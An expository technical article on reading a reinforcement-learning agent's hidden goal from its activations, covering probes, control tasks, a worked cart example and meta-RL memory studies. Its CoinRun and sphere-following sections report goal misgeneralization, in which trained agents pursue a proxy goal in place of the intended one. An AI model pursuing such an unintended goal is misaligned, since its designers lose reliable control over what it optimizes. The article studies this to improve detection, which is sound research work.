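# Reading an agent's current goal from its internal states, separately from physics and layout

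## What it means for an agent to represent its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Many agents always have the same objective, but others get a different one each run, such as fetching a cup in one run and a sponge in the next. To do well, these agents need their behaviour to depend on the current objective. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks therefore ask whether they can read that objective from the network's activity. They also check whether they have read the objective itself or something that tends to go along with it, such as where the objects are or how the agent's body responds to commands.

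### Reward, dynamics and layout

The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ.

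The reward function determines the goal. "Goal identity" means which objective applies in the current episode, when an environment has several possible ones. The dynamics, or physics, are the transition rule. The layout is the positions of the walls, objects and agent.

Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook working in an unfamiliar home, which can be extended to separate reward, dynamics and layout. Asking the robot for soup instead of an omelette changes only the reward. Replacing the gas stove with a slow electric one changes only the dynamics, because turning the knob now has a different effect. Moving the pans to another cupboard changes only the layout. A competent cook would move differently after any of these changes, so a change in movement is poor evidence about which one occurred.

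The division between goal, physics and layout is less tidy in formal definitions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines the reward function separately from everything else so that it can consider several goals in one fixed environment. But its "level", a setting of the environment's free parameters, affects both the starting state and the transition rule. For example, a wall is part of the layout, but it also changes what "step right" does on the square beside it.

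Goal positions cause similar confusion. If the objective is "reach the cheese", moving the cheese changes the layout but not the goal. If the reward sits at an unmarked spot, moving the spot changes the reward function, although the scene looks the same. Beck and colleagues have a toy task of this second kind, in which the agent starts at the centre of a circle and the goal is an unknown point on the circumference. Goal identity and goal position are the same thing in that task but differ in the cheese case, where "we decoded the goal" can refer to either.

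*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that the reward function in a Markov decision process represents the goal, but its numbers have meaning only through the preferences among behaviours that they express. Doubling every reward therefore changes the function but not the goal. A researcher trying to identify the goal is looking for which behaviour the reward favours, which is a separate variable from the size of the expected payoff.

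### Agents that are told, and agents that find out

In the simplest arrangement, the agent receives its goal as an extra input. The policy of such a goal-conditioned agent has the form π(a | s, g), as in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024). The goal g might be a target position, a vector or an instruction in words. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), the system samples a goal at the start of each episode. The reward depends on that goal, while the dynamics are a separate part of the problem.

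Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on a distribution of tasks without telling it which one it currently faces. According to Beck and colleagues, the tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics and starting states. The agent has to identify its task from what happens when it acts, above all from the rewards, which it receives as part of its input. In the circle task, an agent that knows the goal's coordinates walks straight there without exploring, while an agent without them mostly searches along the circumference.

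An adaptive agent here is one that does this searching and adjusting with fixed weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) counts an agent as adaptive only if it changes its behaviour through its record of past interaction, with no further training of the network. Having a prompt is not enough, because the record must contain evidence that can alter later decisions. Many experiments keep the same task for several episodes in a row without clearing the agent's memory, and such a run is easiest to treat as one long episode with resets in the middle.

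### Memory and belief

RL², a standard design that Beck and colleagues describe, shows where the evidence goes. The network is recurrent, meaning that it passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t it computes

φₜ = f_θ(sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, φₜ₋₁)

from the current state, the previous action, the previous reward and the old hidden state, and it chooses its next action from sₜ and φₜ. The weights θ are the same at the last step as at the first. So whatever the agent has found out about this episode's goal, beyond what it can see right now, has to sit in φₜ. That makes the hidden state the obvious place to look.

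There is also a theory of what an ideal memory would contain. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task w as a hidden fact that stays fixed while the agent acts. The agent's belief is the probability of each possible task given the history so far:

p(w | history) ∝ p(w) · p₀(x₀ | w) · ∏ₜ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w) · R(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁, w)

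Here p(w) is how common the task is, p₀ is the chance of the observed starting state, P is the chance of each observed transition, and R is the chance of each observed reward. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be the cup or the sponge, and that touching the right object gives a reward nine times in ten, while touching the wrong one gives a reward once in ten. If the agent touches the cup and gets no reward, its belief in "sponge" should rise from 1/2 to 9/10.

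Suppose a task consists of a goal and a set of dynamics, drawn independently, and the starting state reveals nothing about either. Then the transition factors in the formula depend only on the dynamics and the reward factors only on the goal, so the belief about the task is the product of a belief about the goal and a belief about the dynamics. An ideal agent could keep these two beliefs separate, but whether a trained network does so is an empirical question. If training tends to pair certain goals with certain dynamics, the belief doesn't split this way even for an ideal agent, because evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

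Humplik and colleagues show that the current state and the belief are together enough for optimal action. This does not mean that a good agent must contain the belief in any recognisable form, since a policy can also use the history more directly. Beck and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to identify those differences between tasks that change the best behaviour. If two objectives require the same actions in every training episode, training does not require the network to distinguish them.

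### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) presented probes as a tool for seeing what individual layers contribute. A linear probe predicts ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, the researcher fits W and b on labelled examples, and g turns the result into an output such as probabilities over goals. If the probe predicts the goal on held-out episodes better than a stated baseline, the goal is decodable. The choice of baseline matters a lot because a probe that detects the layout can be mistaken for one that detects the goal.

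Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the network and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's success establishes only a correlation between the activations and the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads.

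A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a part of a network affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network's state that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

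Researchers can intervene by swapping activations during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. They can also remove the direction that the probe found. Barez and colleagues caution that a null result from removal is weak evidence, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. They also list "evaluating alignment or safety" among the inappropriate uses of probing results, a warning that applies to detecting an agent's wrong goal by probing alone.

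### CoinRun and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal. It used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They found a similar pattern in a maze, where an agent trained to reach cheese headed for the corner where the cheese had always been during training.

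Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in a new setting the agent remains capable but earns little reward, because it appears to optimize some other reward function. "Run to the end" is a proxy goal, an objective that agreed with the intended one throughout training but may not agree with it later. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing episode, because the two goals require different behaviour there. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably.

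Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still come within the tolerance that approximate training allows. They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In their grid worlds, this reduced the problem but did not always remove it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether an agent's training can be used to predict how its goal will generalize, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

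The CoinRun study shows how reading a goal from an agent's internal states can mislead. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The critic's estimate was high near the end of the level and hardly changed with the presence of a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Someone who took the critic's output for the agent's goal would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to get to the wall, when it was heading past it.

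Goal misgeneralization can also occur in agents that have to discover their goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept collecting penalties, although its inputs included past reward. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as behaviour consistent with an unintended goal in an agent capable of the intended one. This definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, so a case of goal misgeneralization does not show that the agent represents one.

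### Three things a decoded goal could be

CoinRun is an awkward place to look for a representation of the agent's objective, because the objective never varies. A probe must be trained on examples of at least two goals to tell them apart, so it needs agents whose objective changes between episodes. Suppose an agent works in a room with a cup and a sponge, and a probe on its activations predicts the current target correctly 95% of the time. What does this show about how the agent represents its objective?

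A probe that reads the goal from an agent's activations may only be detecting information that was present in the input. This is almost automatic for a goal-conditioned agent, because it is given the word "cup" and some trace of that word survives in the activations. It can also happen with an adaptive agent if cup episodes tend to take place in rooms with a red floor, since the probe can then pick up the floor color. In that case, the same probe trained on what the agent sees would do about as well.

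The probe may instead have found a belief about which reward applies. If so, it should do no better than the base rates allow before the agent has any evidence, and its output should then shift roughly according to the formula above as rewards come in. This is a stronger finding, because the agent has had to combine observations from different moments, but it still shows only that the agent has knowledge about the reward. The sphere agent, for example, received enough evidence to tell that its partner's order was wrong. Its behaviour doesn't show whether the network registered that evidence and kept following anyway, or never registered it. If the network did register it, a probe could find an accurate belief in an agent that pursues something else.

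The most demanding possibility is that the probe has found the variable that selects what the agent pursues. Abel and Ho treat control over behaviour as the difference between goals and both desires, which may have no effect on action, and habits, which may persist when they no longer make sense. In a classic test they cite, experimenters move the water in a maze. If a briefly trained rat stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal representation. The equivalent test in a network is to change the activations from "cup" to "sponge" in the middle of a run. If the agent then goes to the sponge, wherever it is, and still steers around the furniture, the activations select the target. If it only stumbles, the intervention has probably just disrupted the network's computation.

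An agent may have no internal variable that selects what it pursues. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that probing assumes goals are stored in internal states where a probe can reach them, whereas goal-directed behaviour might instead emerge from the interaction between agent and environment. This is quite plausible for the CoinRun agent, since a rule such as "move right and jump when blocked" would need no separate code for a goal. It is less plausible for an agent that goes to the cup on one occasion and the sponge on another, in the same room with the same physics, because something in its input or memory has to cause the difference. For each agent below, the test is whether the evidence shows that its internal states encode only information from the input, a belief about the reward, or the variable that selects what the agent pursues.

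## How to tell a goal from physics and layout: a worked example

This example uses a cart on a short track to show what a goal probe can get wrong. Nobody trained this agent, and its numbers follow from the definitions. The example resembles the hidden-goal cart task in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), but the details are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

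The track runs from −1 to +1, and the cart starts at 0. At each step the agent presses the left button, the right button or neither, and a press moves the cart by 0.5. The goal g is one end of the track, +1 or −1. The motor sign m is +1 if the motor is normal and −1 if it is reversed, in which case the right button drives the cart left. Two separate coin tosses set g and m at the start of an episode, and the agent learns neither result. It sees its position x, and after each step it receives the reward

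r = −|x − g| + ε

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So g is the goal identity, m is the dynamics, and the starting position is all the layout there is.

### The ideal belief comes apart

For the cart, the formula for an ideal agent's belief becomes

P(g, m | history) ∝ [P(g) · ∏ₜ P(rₜ | xₜ, g)] · [P(m) · ∏ₜ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, m)]

where aₜ is the press at step t. The probabilities of the presses drop out, because the agent chooses them from the history and has no other access to g or m. One bracket contains only g and the other only m, so

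P(g, m | history) = P(g | history) · P(m | history).

A single press settles m, since the cart visibly goes one way or the other. The goal takes longer. Anywhere on the track, the distance to the goal is 1 − gx, so the average reward is x − 1 if the goal is +1 and −x − 1 if it is −1. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking the logarithm gives the evidence that a reward r provides for g = +1:

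ln [P(r | x, +1) / P(r | x, −1)] = 2x(r + 1)

in nats, the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. At position 0 this is zero whatever the reward, because both ends are equally far away. At 0.5, a reward of exactly −0.5 gives 0.5 nats, which raises the belief in +1 from 0.5 to about 0.62. Four such rewards give 2 nats and a belief of about 0.88. Actual rewards scatter a good deal: with the goal at +1, about 31% of the rewards at 0.5 point to the wrong end. At +1 itself an average reward is worth 2 nats, so an agent that wants to find out quickly should drive to one end of the track.

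This separation depends on the independent coin tosses. Suppose that in nine out of ten training episodes, the motor was normal when the goal was +1 and reversed when the goal was −1. One press that revealed a normal motor would then raise the agent's belief in +1 to 0.9, higher than it was after the four rewards, and a probe could seem to decode the goal when it was actually reading what the agent knew about its motor.

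Such a pairing is easy to build in. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation task called ColorGrid, in which a hidden scrambling of the cell labels stands in for unfamiliar physics and a hidden grid of payoffs sets the goal. By default, each of the 10,000 training scramblings comes with its own payoff grid, so an agent that recognised the scrambling could know the payoffs before it received any. One experiment crossed the pools of scramblings and payoff grids, and a goal probe would need that version. The paper also uses a task called Wind, which is close to a two-dimensional version of the cart. The agent can detect the wind only by comparing its commands with its movements, and the goal only from rewards.

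The agent also has to see its position. Let s be 0.5 × (right presses − left presses). As long as the cart stays clear of the ends, its position is ms and its distance from the goal is 1 − gms. If the position were hidden, the rewards would depend on g and m only through their product, so the agent could learn gm perfectly without getting any evidence about g.

### Storing only which button pays

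The blindfolded agent would still reach its goal, because the product is all it needs for choosing a button:

| Goal g | Motor m | Product gm | Button that leads to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | normal (+1) | +1 | right |
| +1 | reversed (−1) | −1 | left |
| −1 | normal (+1) | −1 | left |
| −1 | reversed (−1) | +1 | right |

An agent that does see its position could work the same way, by keeping a single running total. It would add 2s(r + 1) after each reward and treat a positive total as meaning that the right button brings reward. As long as the motor never changes during an episode, this agent does as well as one that stores the goal and the motor separately, so training does not favor separate storage.

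Since g and m are independent, both goals are still equally likely once the product gm is known. But a carelessly designed probe can make a code for the product look like a code for the goal. If the motor is normal in all of the probe's episodes, gm equals g and the probe scores 100%. If the motor varies but the memory also holds m, a flexible enough probe can recover g by multiplying the two, since g = gm · m, even though the agent never did that multiplication. A linear probe can't do this when the memory holds the two numbers on separate axes, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

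An intervention does not necessarily distinguish a stored goal from a stored product, because reversing either one sends the cart to the other end of the track.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a trained agent in a situation close to this one. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and no placement satisfies both. The agent tends to try a placement that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if it is rejected. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, which represents them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Another was associated with successful placements of squares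 in bucket 2.

These features track the parts of a move, as "the right button pays" does. Showing that the network has a code for the rule itself would require further evidence. The method is also biased towards such features, because the autoencoder was trained partly to predict the agent's action preferences. Even without this bias, the game could not have separated goal from dynamics, since the same rule determines both the feedback and whether an object leaves the board.

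### The parked cart

Late in an episode, a competent agent has parked the cart at its goal, so the cart's position reveals g almost perfectly. The position is part of the agent's input, so the activations carry some trace of it whatever else the memory contains. Past presses combined with the motor sign reveal as much. The agent may not even need to remember the evidence. It could follow the policy "once past the centre, keep moving away from it", which requires knowledge of the motor but not of the goal, because the cart's position already shows which way to go.

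The hidden states of real recurrent networks seem to track behaviour closely enough for this to be a worry. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes and video games, then let each one repeat a task over many episodes without clearing its memory. The hidden state settled into a loop, and agents that behaved similarly had loops of similar shape. In the cart example, a probe could use such differences to tell "parked left" from "parked right" and score perfectly even if the network had no separate goal variable.

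### Episodes that separate the explanations

The first step is to vary goal, dynamics and layout independently, in all combinations, in both the agent's training and the probe's data. The starting position has to vary independently too. If the cart usually starts on the goal's side, a probe can often predict the goal from the starting position alone.

Even when the goal varies independently of physics and layout, the cart still parks at its goal, so the test data must also be position-matched, with both goals equally common at each position. Ordinary play supplies few late examples of the cart at the wrong end, because a good agent rarely leaves it there. A researcher can create them by taking over the controls. One press takes the cart to +0.5, where it stands for three more steps while the agent collects four rewards in all. The button for that first press depends on the motor, but neither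 the position nor the presses depend on the goal.

An ideal observer who saw four rewards at 0.5 would name the right goal in 84% of episodes, so that is the ceiling for these data. (The belief of 0.88 above was for four exactly average rewards.) A probe that scored clearly above 84% would be using a leak in the design, such as a difference in how the researcher drove the cart.

The observation baseline is the same probe trained on what the agent sees at that moment. If this includes the latest reward, the baseline can reach 69% here, so a goal probe's accuracy would be evidence of memory at 80% but not at 70%. A probe trained on the entire history estimates the highest accuracy any probe on the memory could reach, because the network computes its memory from that history.

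An untrained network shows how much a probe can recover without any learning by the agent. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's state retains traces of recent inputs, and a probe can learn to add them up. The untrained network should receive the trained agent's recorded histories, because it would produce different episodes if it chose its own actions.

The cross-physics test checks for the product code. The researcher trains the goal probe on episodes with the normal motor and tests it on episodes with the reversed one. If the memory holds g, the probe should do equally well on both. If it holds only gm, the probe should do far worse than chance on the reversed episodes, because reversing the motor flips the relation between the product and the goal. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, since the network might, for example, use a separate code for the goal under each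 motor.

This test does nothing about the parked cart, however, since a cart at +1 is at +1 under either motor. Position-matched data, for their part, do not expose a product code as long as the motor stays normal. The table shows the accuracy to expect if the memory held exactly one of the three things and the researcher had trained the probe under the normal motor in the same situation:

| Memory holds | Parked, normal motor | Parked, reversed motor | Four rewards at +0.5, normal motor | Four rewards at +0.5, reversed motor |
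| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal g | near 100% | near 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Product gm | near 100% | near 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Position x | near 100% | near 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three rows have the same entry in the first column, which is the easiest experiment to run. Only the last column has an entry that differs across all three.

Reversing the motor also lets the intervention distinguish the goal from the product. We can copy the stored variable from an episode with goal +1 and a normal motor into an episode with a reversed motor. If the variable is the goal, the agent should press left and travel to +1. If it is the product, the agent should press right and end up at −1.

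### How much of the work the probe does

A high score may also reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model, with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only do well on it by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context.

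A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that it found anything more in the network. Hewitt and Liang also ran a linear probe on an untrained network, where it scored 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The difference in selectivity was much larger, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

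In the cart example, a probe could memorise positions rather than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar confound in language models. It uses probes to predict which intermediate states of a reasoning chain lead to success, and position is a confound because earlier states succeed more often. Its "origin control" gives all states at the same place in the chain the same random label, while its "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among those states. The real probes beat the within-position control in all 50 cases. The average margin was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other on AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones.

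Both controls carry over directly. The origin control would assign a random goal to each position on the track, so a probe would succeed only to the extent that it could recover the position. The within-position control would shuffle the true goals among episodes in which the cart stood at the same place. The shuffled goals would preserve whatever the position reveals about the true goal, so if a probe scored higher on the true goals, it would have to be using something else in the memory. All moments of an episode should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, because they share a goal and a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the episode.

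*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified a weakness in control tasks after getting contradictory results. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which suggested that it was unselective, but another test had ranked it as the most selective. The paper proposes that a representation may contain the information needed to predict labels even when they are assigned at random. The cart's memory, for example, must contain the position, so a high score on the origin control need not mean that the probe is too powerful.

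Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. Imagine a sender who knows the goal labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first batch of t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch more cheaply, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total cost is

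L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(batch i+1 | activations, probe trained on batches 1 to i)

where K is the number of possible labels. For the cart K is 2, so an uncompressed label costs one bit. If the goal lies along one axis of the memory, the probe needs few examples and the total is short. If the probe has to assemble the goal from gm and m, it will need more examples and the total will be longer, even if the final accuracy is the same. In the position-matched episodes, the four rewards leave about half a bit of uncertainty about each goal on average, and no probe can compress the labels below that.

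Description length distinguished cases where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 163. In a separate comparison, a probe on the next layer up scored 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in a randomly initialised one, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. A short code still doesn't rule out the parked-cart problem, because the position is very easy to read.

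### XLand-MiniGrid as a testbed

The full design needs an environment in which researchers can set goals and physics separately. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides a library of small grid worlds that allow this. The agent sees only a patch of the grid and can carry one object at a time. A rule transforms objects, for instance by turning a pyramid and a square on neighbouring tiles into a ball. A goal only tests a condition, such as whether the agent holds a certain ball. The library offers 14 kinds of working goal and 11 kinds of working rule. It encodes goals and rules separately, can change either between resets, and by default shows neither to the agent.

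The ready-made tasks would not suit a goal probe. The generator picks a goal and works backwards from it, choosing rules that produce the objects the goal requires and placing the starting objects accordingly. The rules and the objects in view, apart from some distractors, are therefore evidence about the goal. But researchers can write their own tasks, and a four-way version of the cart is easy to specify. Every episode starts with a pyramid, a square and a star. Under one set of rules, the pyramid and the square make a red ball, while the pyramid and the star make a green ball. The other set swaps the colours. The goal is either to hold the red ball or to hold the green one.

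Whether the agent should carry the pyramid to the square or the star then depends only on the combination of goal and rules, just as the cart's button depended on gm. The agent could succeed just by remembering that the square gives reward. The cross-physics test would train a probe to tell red from green under one set of rules and test it under the other.

Repeated trials of the same task would solve the position problem. At each reset the objects land in new places while the agent keeps its memory, so a researcher could probe just after the reset, before the agent has moved towards anything. The room grid does not change between resets, so varying the walls as well would require combining several of the available grids. Nikulin and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that receives the goal and rules as input, and a researcher could use it to check that the probe works.

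The agent has to be competent for any of this to be informative. Nikulin and colleagues' standard adaptive agent was still well short of optimal on their most varied set of tasks after a trillion training steps, and it did much worse on kinds of goal they had left out of training. Four combinations of three objects should be far easier, but this too is a guess until someone trains the agent.

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that had run the full design, in this environment or another. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) did apply description-length probes to XLand-MiniGrid agents in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. They probed for features such as whether the target was visible, which subgoal the agent had reached and what it was carrying. They appear to have trained a separate agent for each task. If so, each agent's final goal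 never varied, and a goal probe would have had nothing to distinguish.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, combined most of the probe controls in one experiment in the same environment, with a fixed goal of picking up a red ball. An agent with memory had beaten one without by 25 percentage points, apparently because it remembered where things were. A linear probe decoded the time step from the agent's memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained and tested the probe on different maps, and compared it with probes on the untrained network, the raw observation, a network whose memory was erased at every step, and shuffled labels. When a memory-free agent of the same size received the time step as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory, so most of what had looked like memory of the environment was a count of the steps so far.

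## Agents that must work out a hidden goal from rewards

Researchers have trained agents on tasks much like the imaginary cart in the worked example. Most of these agents use RL², the recurrent design described earlier, and most of the research compares the agent's memory with the belief of an ideal observer. There is good evidence that such agents carry information about the hidden goal from one step to the next, but much less that they store the goal separately from the physics, mainly because the physics hardly ever changed in these experiments.

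### RL² and the first studies of its memory

Two groups developed this design at about the same time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, each trained a recurrent network with an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm and found that the network's activity then implemented a second, much faster one. *RL²* trains the agent to maximise its total reward over several attempts at the same task, and the agent keeps its hidden state between attempts. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this gives the agent a reason to explore without a separate instruction, because later attempts go better if it learns about the task early.

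In one of the original RL² experiments, Duan and colleagues generated small environments with 10 states and 5 actions. They drew both the average rewards and the transition probabilities at random, which are the two things a goal probe has to tell apart. With 10 attempts per environment, RL² earned 156.2 on average, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With 100 attempts, RL² earned less than the best hand-designed algorithm, 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9. They measured only the reward, so the results show that one network can cope with unknown rewards and unknown dynamics together, but not how it stores them.

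*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to examine the memory of such agents closely. It used 14 simpler tasks whose ideal solutions could be computed. In ten, the network predicted the next observation in a random sequence. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, and a second network could translate the trained networks' memory into the ideal belief with very little error.

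Translating the belief back into the memory worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. An ideal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter, but a network may end up in a different state after each sequence. A bandit has essentially no physics to separate from the goal. Pulling a lever produces a reward and changes nothing else, so only the payouts could vary.

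Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also concluded that the memory acts as a belief, but they did not use a probe. They trained a comparison agent whose memory they erased after every attempt, and from the second attempt on they told it which task it was in. They reasoned that if RL² performed just as well, its memory must be carrying the same information. They tested this on a bandit in which one of two levers always gave a reward, and on a corridor with the goal at the left or right end. The two agents performed alike in both. On the bandit, each earned about 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, the average expected from guessing once and then always being right.

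This is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. In both tasks, the first attempt fully reveals the goal, so the ideal belief is always either 50% or 100%, and the experiment can't show whether the memory would track anything in between. The corridor's controls also worked the same way every time, so the goal was on the left exactly when going left was rewarded. An agent that remembered only which action was rewarded would also have matched the comparison agent.

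### Training the memory to predict

Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, took up the mismatch that Mikulik's group had found. They asked whether a memory that has to predict what happens next comes closer to the ideal belief than a memory trained only to earn reward. They used six kinds of task, all simple enough for the ideal belief and the best policy to be computable:

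| Task | What the agent has to find out | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-armed bandit | How often each lever pays | Payouts |
| Dynamic bandit | Which of two payout rates each lever has at the moment | Payouts |
| Tiger | Which of two doors hides a tiger | Listening, which costs 1 point and is right 70% or 80% of the time |
| Dynamic Tiger | The same, but the tiger may switch doors at each step | Listening |
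| Oracle bandit | Which of ten levers pays 5 instead of 1 | Payouts, including those of an eleventh "oracle" lever |
| Latent goal cart | Whether the goal is at +1 or −1 on a track | Noisy rewards that fall with distance from the goal |

In the Tiger tasks, opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so an agent does better if it listens several times first. The oracle bandit is harder to learn. Its oracle lever gives a reward equal to a tenth of the target lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the target. This reward is small, so pulling the oracle lever only helps an agent that remembers the number and acts on it. Over an episode of six pulls, ignoring the discount on later rewards, an agent that consults the oracle first and then pulls the target five times earns 25.55 on average, while one that tries the ordinary levers one by one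 until it hits the target earns 14.4.

The dynamics stayed the same from one episode to the next in all six tasks. In the dynamic versions, a lever's payout rate or the tiger's position changed during an episode, but always according to the same probabilities, so the agent could learn those probabilities during training and build them into its weights. On the cart, a given command always produced the same movement, so the agent only had to find out where the reward was.

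The standard agent in the study was an RL² network with a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a much narrower "bottleneck" layer, from which the rest of the network chose the action. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck describes a probability distribution qₜ over a small code mₜ. Two extra networks use this code and the chosen action aₜ to predict the next observation oₜ₊₁ and the next reward rₜ₊₁. At each step, training increases

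log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − 0.01 · KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

averaged over codes drawn from qₜ. The first two terms go up when the predictions improve. The last one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved since the previous step, so the memory pays a small price for changing its contents without good reason. This resembles the way a belief works: it starts from the old belief and shifts as far as the new evidence requires.

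In the cart task, predicting the reward well requires estimating how likely each goal is. The predictive agent's memory learned only from prediction errors, while a separate policy network learned from reward how to use the bottleneck code. Unlike in some of the designs in the next section, both predictors read the same code, so nothing in the training encouraged the agent to store reward and physics separately.

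### State machine simulation

To compare the two kinds of memory with the ideal belief, Kuo and colleagues used the method that Mikulik and colleagues had adapted from theoretical computer science. It treats an agent as a state machine, which consists of two rules. One updates the state, sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), and the other produces the output, yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the latest input. For a recurrent agent, s is its memory. For the ideal agent, s is the belief, or a summary that determines it. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a translation φ from N's states into M's states such that, for every state s that N can reach and every input x,

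φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)).

The first condition requires that translating and then updating give the same result as updating and then translating. The second requires the outputs to agree. If each machine simulates the other, they do the same computation.

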